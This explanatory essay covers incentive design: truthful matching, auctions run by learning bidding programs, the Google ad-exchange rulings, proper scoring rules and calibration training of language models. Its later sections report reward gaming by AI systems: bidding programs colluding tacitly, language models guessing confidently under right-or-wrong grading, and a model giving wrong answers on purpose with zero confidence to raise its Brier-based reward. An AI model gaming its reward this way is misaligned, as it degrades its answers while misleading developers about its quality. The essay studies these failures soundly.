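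The best-known field evidence comes from a high-stakes admissions system with no prices. Israel assigns places in graduate psychology programmes using applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. Applicants rank programmes, and the algorithm first applies to each person's top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps its favourites and rejects the rest. The algorithm then sends each rejected application to the next choice on that applicant's list, and repeats the process until no applications move. Because acceptances are provisional, ranking an unlikely programme first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere. A truthful ranking is a dominant strategy, and the organisers told applicants so in many ways.

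Some programmes offered positions both with and without funding. Applicants had little reason to prefer the unfunded version, since the money had no conditions, nobody published the rankings, and applicants knew that funding counted as a sign of ability. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2016) examined the 704 lists that included an unfunded position in a programme with funded ones. Of these, 137 (over 19%) ranked the unfunded position higher or left the funded one out. Weaker applicants did this more often. In a separate laboratory experiment, lowering participants' expectations of being wanted caused them to misreport more. The published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), adds that surveys suggest other kinds of misreporting.

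The link with weaker applicants suggests that many of these errors did little harm. An applicant with no chance of funding loses nothing by leaving it off the list, much as a bidder who is sure to lose can bid anything. But applicants can't be certain how a programme will judge them, and those who were too pessimistic risked giving up money with no benefit in return.

Applicants who misreport in this way are making a mistake rather than gaming the rule, because they gain nothing. Their reports still spoil the data. A ministry that used the rankings to learn what applicants wanted would conclude that almost a fifth of this group preferred not to be paid. Better advice or a simpler format should reduce such mistakes, whereas skilled participants are the most likely to find an exploit. The Israeli lists are therefore good evidence that people may misreport even when a rule rewards honesty, but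 weak evidence that anyone can gain by doing so.

### When software does the bidding

Automated tools now place most bids for online advertising, where one advertiser may take part in thousands of auctions a day. Even after that many auctions, whether the software finds a dominant strategy depends on how it learns.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports simulations in which two programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each kept an estimate of how much every possible bid would earn, usually made the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and updated the estimate for the bid it made. Bids moved in steps of 0.05. In both first-price and second-price auctions, the competitive outcome in a single round is for both programs to bid 0.95, the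 highest bid below 1. The paper covers 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. Under the second-price rule, the programs converged to the competitive outcome. Under the first-price rule, the average bid was 0.24, although nobody had programmed the bidders to cooperate and they kept no record of past rounds that they could use to punish each other.

Further simulations pointed mainly to whether the winner's payment depends on its own bid, rather than to the dominant strategy. Suppose both programs bid 0.2 and one of them experiments with higher bids. In a first-price auction, it earns most by winning as cheaply as possible, so it settles at 0.25, one step above its rival. When the rival reacts, the two meet again at a low bid. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid, so nothing pulls that bid down, and the two tend to meet at a higher one.

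Low bids are also less stable under the second-price rule. When both programs bid 0.2, each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average. In a second-price auction, a program that bids any higher wins every time at a price of 0.2 and earns 0.8. In a first-price auction, a higher bid improves on 0.4 only if it is below 0.6, so a program that tries 0.8 learns that bidding high earns less. Adding a third bidder raised revenue in the first-price auctions but didn't end the collusion.

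Telling the programs the lowest bid that would have won did end the low bidding. A program can then also update its estimates for bids it didn't make. If its rival has moved up to 0.4, the program lowers its estimate for its old bid of 0.3, which would have earned nothing, and stops going back to it. With this feedback, an auction that doesn't reward honest bids can be as competitive as one that does, at least between two simple programs whose values never change. Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

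Other programs fail to become truthful even in a truthful auction. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies bidding programs that learn after every round what each possible bid would have earned, and gradually shift towards the bids with the best record. If two such programs have fixed values of 100 and 80, the one with the higher value soon learns to bid above 80 almost every time. From then on the other loses whether it bids 50, 70 or 80, so its results don't favour 80 over 50, and it can keep bidding below its value forever. The winner then pays less than 80, and the seller earns less than the theory predicts.

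Aggarwal and colleagues proved this for a broad class of deterministic truthful auctions, provided that the stronger bidder learns at least as fast as the weaker one. If the weaker bidder learns strictly faster, its bids do reach its true value in many of these auctions, including the second-price auction. The problem also depends on the bidders' ranking staying the same from round to round. The researchers cite an earlier proof that similar programs become truthful when every bidder draws a new value each round, because everyone then sometimes has a real chance of winning. Much like the weaker Israeli applicants, the weaker program gains little from being accurate because it is likely to lose.

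The remedy is to make dishonesty cost something every time, and Aggarwal and colleagues show that a small amount of randomness in any truthful auction can do this. One way to see how is to suppose that in a few rounds the operator ignores the auction, picks one bidder at random and offers it the item at a random price between 0 and 100, with a sale only if the bid is at least that high. A bidder with a value of 80 who bids 60 now misses every offer between 60 and 80. That happens in a fifth of such rounds and costs 10 on average, for an expected loss of 2. In general, the loss is half the square of the error, divided by 100, so only the exact truth avoids it. (A similar quadratic penalty appears in some proper scoring rules for forecasts.)

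The random rounds cost the seller revenue because they sometimes give the item to the bidder who values it less. Over T rounds, an operator who keeps to one truthful rule may lose revenue on the order of T to the power ¾, compared with a second-price auction among honest bidders. An operator who starts with a randomised auction, to speed up the learning, and switches to the second-price rule at a date fixed in advance can reduce the loss to about the square root of T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a loss of roughly 1,000 times the highest possible value instead of 32,000 times. The date has to be fixed in advance because bidders might otherwise change their bids to influence it.

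An auction rule that rewards an honest bid in each round doesn't necessarily reward honest instructions to the program that makes the bids. The advertiser has to tell the program what a sale is worth, and Aggarwal and colleagues cite a result by Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan that an honest answer is not always the advertiser's best choice.

Side payments do more damage. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user set a policy under which their program pays rival programs according to what they bid. In the earlier example with values of 100 and 80, the stronger bidder's program could offer the weaker one a payment of 1 whenever it bids zero. The weaker program would lose and earn nothing if it bid honestly, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 1. The stronger one then gets the item for a total of 1 instead of 80. This works like a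 traditional bidding ring, except that nobody has to meet or agree to anything, because one user sets the payment policy and the other user's program learns to respond to it.

Kolumbus and colleagues proved that, in second-price auctions with any number of bidders whose values differ, it is never stable for all of them to refrain from such payments. When users choose their payment policies in their own interest, the bidders can capture almost all the value and the seller's revenue can fall towards zero. In first-price auctions with two bidders, revenue is low but stays above zero. These theorems describe long-run behaviour and assume that a channel for the payments exists and that users leave their policies unchanged long enough for the programs to adapt. Under those conditions, the dominant strategy of bidding honestly offers no protection, because the payments change what each bid is worth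 to the program that makes it.

### Google's ad exchange

In online advertising, Google has run the auction while also serving many of the sellers and buyers. Publishers can manage their advertising space with its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers. Its exchange, AdX, auctions that space in the fraction of a second while a page loads, and advertisers can buy it through Google's AdWords.

In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its products in those markets together. Google's share of the worldwide ad server market was 91%, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025). The judge took Google's ability to keep charging a 20% fee on AdX, its ad exchange, while other exchanges cut their fees,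 as evidence of monopoly power (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). She rejected a third claim, about the networks that serve advertisers, and Google said it would appeal the parts it had lost.

The ruling describes three policies that affected the auctions directly, according to Simpson Thacher. "First Look" gave bids on AdX a chance to win before anyone considered bids from other exchanges, so an AdX bid of $4 could take a space for which another exchange would have paid $6. "Last Look" let AdX adjust its bids after seeing the highest bid from a rival exchange, in an auction that was otherwise sealed. If the rival had offered $5, an AdX buyer willing to pay $7 could win with $5.01, where a buyer bidding blind might have offered $6. "Unified Pricing" rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, which would have been an obvious way to respond.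 (The dollar amounts are illustrations and don't come from the ruling.)

All of this could happen with every advertiser bidding honestly. The operator changed which bids counted and who saw them first, so the winner was no longer reliably the buyer who valued the space most, and the price no longer reflected full competition. The court ruled on monopoly and did not find that Google had invented second bids. The judge wrote that a "fundamentally unfair auction process" might have been a permissible choice for a company without monopoly power.

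The accusation closest to Vickrey's auction has not been proven. A group of states led by Texas has accused Google of running "Project Bernanke", which Law Street Media's *State AGs Prevail with Preliminary Antitrust Ruling in Digital Advertising Case* describes as a scheme to boost advertisers' bids on AdX. In 2022 a New York judge, Kevin Castel, accepted the allegation as part of a plausible claim, which only allowed the case to proceed. JPML's *MDL 3010 Transfer Order*, from the panel that assigns related federal cases to one judge, treats liability for another programme, "Project Poirot", as unresolved. A Texas court ruled that the states could take their antitrust and deceptive-practice claims to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). It then postponed the trial until the Virginia case reached a final judgment, as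 Berg (2025) reported in *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*.

In October 2025 Castel held that the Virginia findings bound Google in lawsuits brought by publishers and advertisers, as the law firm DLA Piper's *New York federal court applies broad preclusive effect* (2025) explains. In her decision on remedies, announced on 2 September 2026, Brinkema declined to break up the business but ordered changes to the auctions. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* lists a ban on First Look and Last Look for display advertising on the open web, an end to unified pricing, and a right for publishers to set different minimum prices for different bidders. The US Department of Justice (2026) adds that the order forbids Google to favour itself in bidding, and that Google agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. The government had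 wanted more transparency, but Google won't have to publish the code that decides auctions in its ad server, according to Rijo (2026) in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*.

A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, is sceptical, arguing that the judge played down the plaintiffs' evidence that Google devised a new tactic each time it withdrew a policy its customers found unfair. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reported that the European Commission, looking at the same conduct, thought only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it. A sale would remove the operator's reason to favour its own exchange, whereas the American order leaves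 that reason in place and relies on the monitor to catch any favouritism.

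## How do proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts?

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the forecaster's best choice, even though one afternoon's weather can't prove a 70% forecast of rain right or wrong. As in a second-price auction, this works without anyone being able to inspect the private belief, and the proof is about as short. It relies on assumptions about what forecasters want and what they can influence, which often fail in contests, in public announcements and on television.

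### Brier's penalty

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950) published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wrote that forecasters at places like the US Weather Bureau, where he worked, may choose the forecast they expect to score well, because that can be easier than predicting the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and wanted a grading system that gave forecasters no reason to do it.

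His answer was to penalise the square of the error. If a forecaster states a probability q, the penalty is (1−q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every figure.) A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. A dishonest forecast therefore increases the average penalty by the square of the difference between q and p.

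The logarithmic score, the other standard rule, gives a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1−q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is again lowest at q = p. The logarithmic score penalises false certainty much more heavily, since a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, compared with 1 under Brier's rule.

The table gives the expected penalties for someone who believes the chance of rain is 70%. The last column uses the size of the error without squaring it.

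| Stated chance | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error rewards exaggeration. Its expected value is a straight line in q, so the lowest point is always at one end. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses it as an example of an improper rule, under which the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. A forecaster who thinks rain is 51% likely therefore gets the lowest expected error by reporting 100%. Under Brier's rule, each further step of exaggeration increases the expected penalty by more than the last. For a forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely, reporting 80% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and going from 80% to 90% adds another 0.03.

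An honest forecast can still be inaccurate. In a series of 85 forecasts that Brier reports, rain followed only about half the time when forecasters had put its chance at 80% or more. But the score also gives forecasters a reason to study the weather, because they can score better by learning to tell likely rain from less likely rain. Suppose it rains on 70% of days. A forecaster who says 70% every day gets an average penalty of 0.21. Another forecaster can tell days with a 90% chance of rain from equally common days with a 50% chance, and forecasts accordingly. Their average penalty is 0.09 on the first kind of day and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 overall.

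### The curve behind every proper rule

Brier's rule and the logarithmic rule are two of infinitely many proper scoring rules. John McCarthy and Leonard Savage described the general form of these rules, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

Any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards like a bowl defines a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who states q is scored on the straight line that touches the curve at q. The reward is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p expects the average of those two heights, weighted by p and 1−p, which is the line's height at p. The curve lies above each of these lines except at the point where they touch, so the line that touches it at p is the highest one there. The forecaster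 therefore expects the largest reward from stating p.

For Brier's rule, the curve is −p(1−p). Stating 0.9 selects a line that runs from −0.81 at p = 0 to −0.01 at p = 1. At p = 0.7, the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21. These are the penalties in the table with the sign reversed.

Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule also comes from such a curve. Under any proper rule, each possible report gives an expected score that is a straight line in p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. A designer can choose where the curve bends most, which is where misstating p lowers the expected score most. If part of the curve is straight, an honest report there still earns the highest expected score, but other reports can earn the same. For example, a rule based only on whether the outcome forecast as likelier happened gives forecasts of 51% and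 99% the same score.

Two proper rules can also disagree about who forecasts better. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true chance is 70%, one forecaster says 90% and the other says 51%. Brier's rule favours the second forecaster, while the spherical score, also proper, favours the first.

Small adjustments can make a proper rule improper. Rain is harder to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so meteorologists often report a "skill score", the improvement over a forecast based on long-run local averages. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The incentive to hedge may be small, since Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging a Brier skill score shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

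### Choosing the questions

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, can't affect the event and don't choose which questions to answer. McCarthy's 1956 paper stated the second assumption explicitly, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, and most later work has kept it.

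Online forecasting platforms usually let people choose their questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this causes a problem if a platform rewards a low average Brier score. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, the best forecast for a fair coin toss is 50%, which scores 0.25 and would worsen their average. The forecasts the platform receives may all be honest, but few will be on uncertain questions, where people may need them most.

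Measuring each forecaster against the crowd helps with hard questions but discourages people from answering when the crowd is already confident. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event is impossible, correcting the crowd improves on its score by only a few thousandths of a point. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this answer would lower their average. Adding up the margins instead of averaging them removes the problem, but it makes copying the crowd on every question better than leaving questions blank. One of the two, who was among the top 50 forecasters on the platform Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 there within a few months by copying the crowd this way.

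A fixed list of questions that every forecaster must answer avoids these problems. Weather bureaus come close to this, because their forecasters can't skip days that are hard to predict.

### When only first place pays

Most forecasting contests rank entrants by a proper score and give the prize to the leader. Entrants then want the best chance of finishing first, which often requires a different forecast from the one with the best expected score.

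Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance, and Bob believes 90% and says so. If Ann honestly states 80%, she beats Bob only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she states 95%, she beats him whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating raises her expected Brier penalty by only 0.0225 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

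Entrants in real contests do this deliberately. Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, runs an annual contest to predict the results of the American college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

No contest that picks its winner by a fixed calculation can make honesty strictly best in every case. Such a contest has only as many possible results as it has entrants, while a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast never affect who wins. Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery. Let R be 1 minus an entrant's Brier penalty. With n entrants, each wins with probability

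1/n + (1/n)(own R − average R of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1. An entrant can't influence the others' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected R, which an honest forecast does. Ann expects to win 50.5% of the time if she states 80%, but only 49.4% if she states 95%. The lottery also rewards honesty whatever an entrant's attitude to risk. A cautious person who receives cash according to a Brier score may move their forecast towards 50% to avoid a large loss, but when there is only one prize, everybody prefers a higher chance of winning it.

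The drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. The scores also have to be bounded, which rules out the logarithmic rule. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest forecasts can do better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

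With many events, the operator can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but this can require many events. If one of two forecasters always states the true probability and the other is always 14 percentage points off, the better one wins each lottery about 51% of the time and needs roughly 6,800 events to have a 95% chance of the prize. This version guarantees honesty only if forecasters regard the events as unrelated, which would exclude state elections held on the same day.

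Whether exaggeration does harm depends on how the operator uses the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, but reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can make use of honest reports.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

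A published forecast can alter the event it describes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper that predicts how likely a bank is to suffer a run. Readers see the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. An honest forecast is therefore one that is correct after people have reacted to it, and more than one forecast may meet this condition. In their example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once announced.

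Honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% have expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster who cares only about the score would rather face a question where the honest forecast is 10% or 90% than one where it is 60%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. The expected penalty is the same whether the bank is probably safe or probably facing a run.

When a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast may not be honest. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% plus half the probability a newspaper states. The only honest forecast is 60%, with an expected penalty of 0.24. If the newspaper falsely announces that a run is certain, the chance rises to 80%. The forecast is then wrong one time in five, so the expected penalty is 0.20, the lowest available. The best forecast is closer to honest when the newspaper has less influence. For example, if the chance is 48%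 plus a fifth of the stated probability, the best forecast is about 63% and the resulting chance is about 61%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper rule, one where honesty is the only best choice. If the way forecasts influence events varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes under Brier's rule. The distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true one averaged 0.10.

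For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a proper rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But the reward for accuracy then has to vary enormously from one probability to another. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a human expert who would earn millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds and a few cents at probabilities near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows with the forecaster's influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found an incentive to manipulate events in a yes-or-no model with audits, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it.

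Another solution is to change how the forecaster searches for a better score. In the first bank example, suppose the newspaper announces 100%, observes that the chance is now 80%, and announces 80% next time. The chance falls to 70%, then 65%, and the forecasts approach the honest 60%. At each step the newspaper treats the last observed chance as fixed, so it never takes advantage of its power to move it. (Some methods of training AI systems work this way.)

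Competition can also help if forecasters are paid according to how much better they score than their rivals. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasters who tell a decision maker what would happen under each option. If one forecaster's gain is always another's loss, none has a reason to steer the decision, because steering it towards a more predictable option would make the task easier for the rivals too.

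### Forecasters with an audience

A scoring rule may matter little to television forecasters, who have viewers to please. The statistician Nate Silver, in a passage quoted on Econlib, argues that viewers resent unexpected rain much more than unexpected sunshine, which gives forecasters a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told him that with "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". Silver also mentions a study of Kansas City, where it stayed dry about a third of the time after a television meteorologist had put the chance of rain at 100%.

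*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 American locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The channel made this forecast 4,930 times, so bad luck can't explain the gap.

Under Brier's rule, an overstatement of this size would add about 0.02 per forecast to the penalty. Because the penalty for small errors is so low, even a weak outside motive will shift the forecast a little. If viewers' approval is worth b Brier points per unit of stated probability, a forecaster who believes the probability is p does best to report p + b/2. An operator can reduce this shift by paying more for accuracy. Paying ten times as much per Brier point cuts the shift to a tenth.

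It isn't clear that viewers caused the channel's bias. Bickel and Kim suggest that the editing software may have been responsible. Forecasters changed a description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the probabilities to fit, apparently treating all those below 30% as nearly the same. Rose's remark shows that the channel knew of the motive, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the motive explains.

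Other stations have erred in the opposite direction. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) followed two media sources in Oklahoma City that published numerical chances of rain up to a week ahead. Both understated the chance of rain overall, and rain fell on about 12% of the days for which they had given a 0% chance. Pleasing viewers therefore can't fully explain bias in media forecasts.

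### The record in weather and tournaments

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is easy to check for rain because weather stations record the outcome regardless of the forecast. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from the National Weather Service and two commercial providers, collected over two years from November 2008. A sample that large makes habitual exaggeration easy to detect.

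Bickel and Kim found that even The Weather Channel's short-range forecasts were well calibrated when they gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%. The Brier penalty for its same-day forecasts was about 36% lower than the penalty for always stating the average frequency of rain. The computer forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, did worse than always stating that average. Human editing seems to have added skill as well as bias.

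The record of forecasting tournaments is more mixed. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, ranked people by Brier score and named the top 2% "superforecasters". Witkowski and colleagues say it is well established that people who forecast well on past questions also do well on later ones, so such rankings do reflect real skill. But a cut-off at the top 2% creates some of the same incentives as a prize for first place. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen proved that the scoring rule on the public platform Good Judgment Open wasn't proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a probability much higher than the one they believed. They also found that cash prizes for the top places in Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their forecasts.

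The honesty proof assumes that forecasters are paid directly according to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues say this is rare outside laboratories. Large prizes usually depend on rank, like the $1 million that Netflix offered for the best predictions of its users' film ratings. The strongest optimisation pressure has therefore been in contests, where the proof doesn't apply, and large sums have rarely depended directly on a proper score.

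## What happens when AI systems are trained on a scoring rule?

Developers usually train AI systems on a scoring rule by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, in small steps that each improve the score a little. After many thousands of steps, the model tends to exploit whatever the formula permits, including things the designer didn't notice. If the theory of scoring rules carries over to machines, training should produce whatever the score is proper for and leave everything else to chance. Experiments with language models and weather models are mostly consistent with this, although training sometimes fails to find the behaviour that would score best.

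### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns none, so abstaining is never the best response. Only one of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and the credit was minimal.

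OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. It answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points and an abstention scores zero, a model with a chance p of being right expects

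p − (1−p)t/(1−t)

from answering, which is positive only when p is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess that is 75% likely to be right earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are expensive.

Researchers tested four leading models of 2025 with a simple filter against errors. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the filter cut GPT-5's correct answers from 49% to 42% and its wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the filter. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the filter improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested for wrong answers. (With no penalty, it chose the better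 of the two answers instead of abstaining.) Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero without the filter at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

### Training on the penalty itself

A developer could use the same penalty as a training reward, but this has worked less well in practice than in theory. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew a random threshold for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The threshold had little effect on the trained model's behaviour. The model abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty, and it was still overconfident when the penalty was highest.

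*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure. A small language model was trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right.

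This happens because hard questions push the model to answer less early in training, and since it uses much the same internal machinery for every question, it also answers fewer easy ones. Once it answers only one question in a thousand, it almost never earns the points that would teach it which questions are worth answering. Developers usually add a second term to the reward that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades by the same factor as the learning signal. When they removed the hard questions' effect on the reward in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps. As a model stops answering, its average reward rises from below zero to zero, so a developer watching the training curve sees steady improvement.

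The training method can also change the effective penalty. A common method samples a group of responses to each question and rescales the rewards within the group. If only one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the rescaled reward depends on whether the answer was right and not on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 points then works like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%.

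*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty, even when it works, trains the model for a single confidence threshold. Settings that require different thresholds, such as a hospital and a pub quiz, would therefore need different models.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

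R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The first term pays for being right and the second is Brier's penalty.

Researchers trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error a model would get by always claiming complete certainty at that accuracy. Adding a Brier score term to the reward cut the calibration error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%.

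Some of the improvement carried over to six other sets of questions. On these, training on correctness alone had raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training on the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. The model's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, too much to show reliably which answers were wrong.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward by starting from the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 after the model has answered and stated its confidence q. If q is below t, the examiner records an abstention. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. For any given t, these scores create the same incentives as the penalty t/(1−t). Averaged over all thresholds, the reward is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, as in the formula above. One reward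 therefore covers every threshold, and a user can choose after training how cautious the model should be.

In their tests on 100 very hard mathematics problems, a small model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.56 when trained on correctness alone, and it was no less accurate. The reward also avoids the collapse in which a model stops answering. When Che and colleagues trained a model in a similar way on their mixture of easy and hard questions, the share of easy questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

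### Answering wrongly on purpose

When a language model states its confidence in an answer, the event it forecasts is whether that answer is correct. This breaks the assumption that forecasters can't affect the event, because the model also chooses the answer. It can make a forecast of failure come true by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when this pays. Let k be the weight on Brier's penalty. A model with a chance c of answering correctly does best to state c, because the rule is proper. Its expected reward is then

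c − k[c(1−c)² + (1−c)c²] = c − kc(1−c).

With k = 1, an honest attempt has an expected score of c², which rises with c. With k = 2, the expected score is c(2c−1), which is negative whenever c is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores zero in both cases, so when k = 2 it beats an honest attempt at any question the model would probably get wrong.

| Chance of a correct answer | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus twice the penalty |
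|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The model states its confidence honestly in every row, which is all that the propriety proof guarantees. The quality of the answers suffers, and the proof does not cover that. The exploit doesn't require an intention to deceive, since training reinforces the responses that scored higher.

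Tan and colleagues looked for this behaviour by training a 3-billion-parameter model under many different rewards. The table gives its percentage accuracy on some of the test questions. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified is a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath-103K, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard |
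|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
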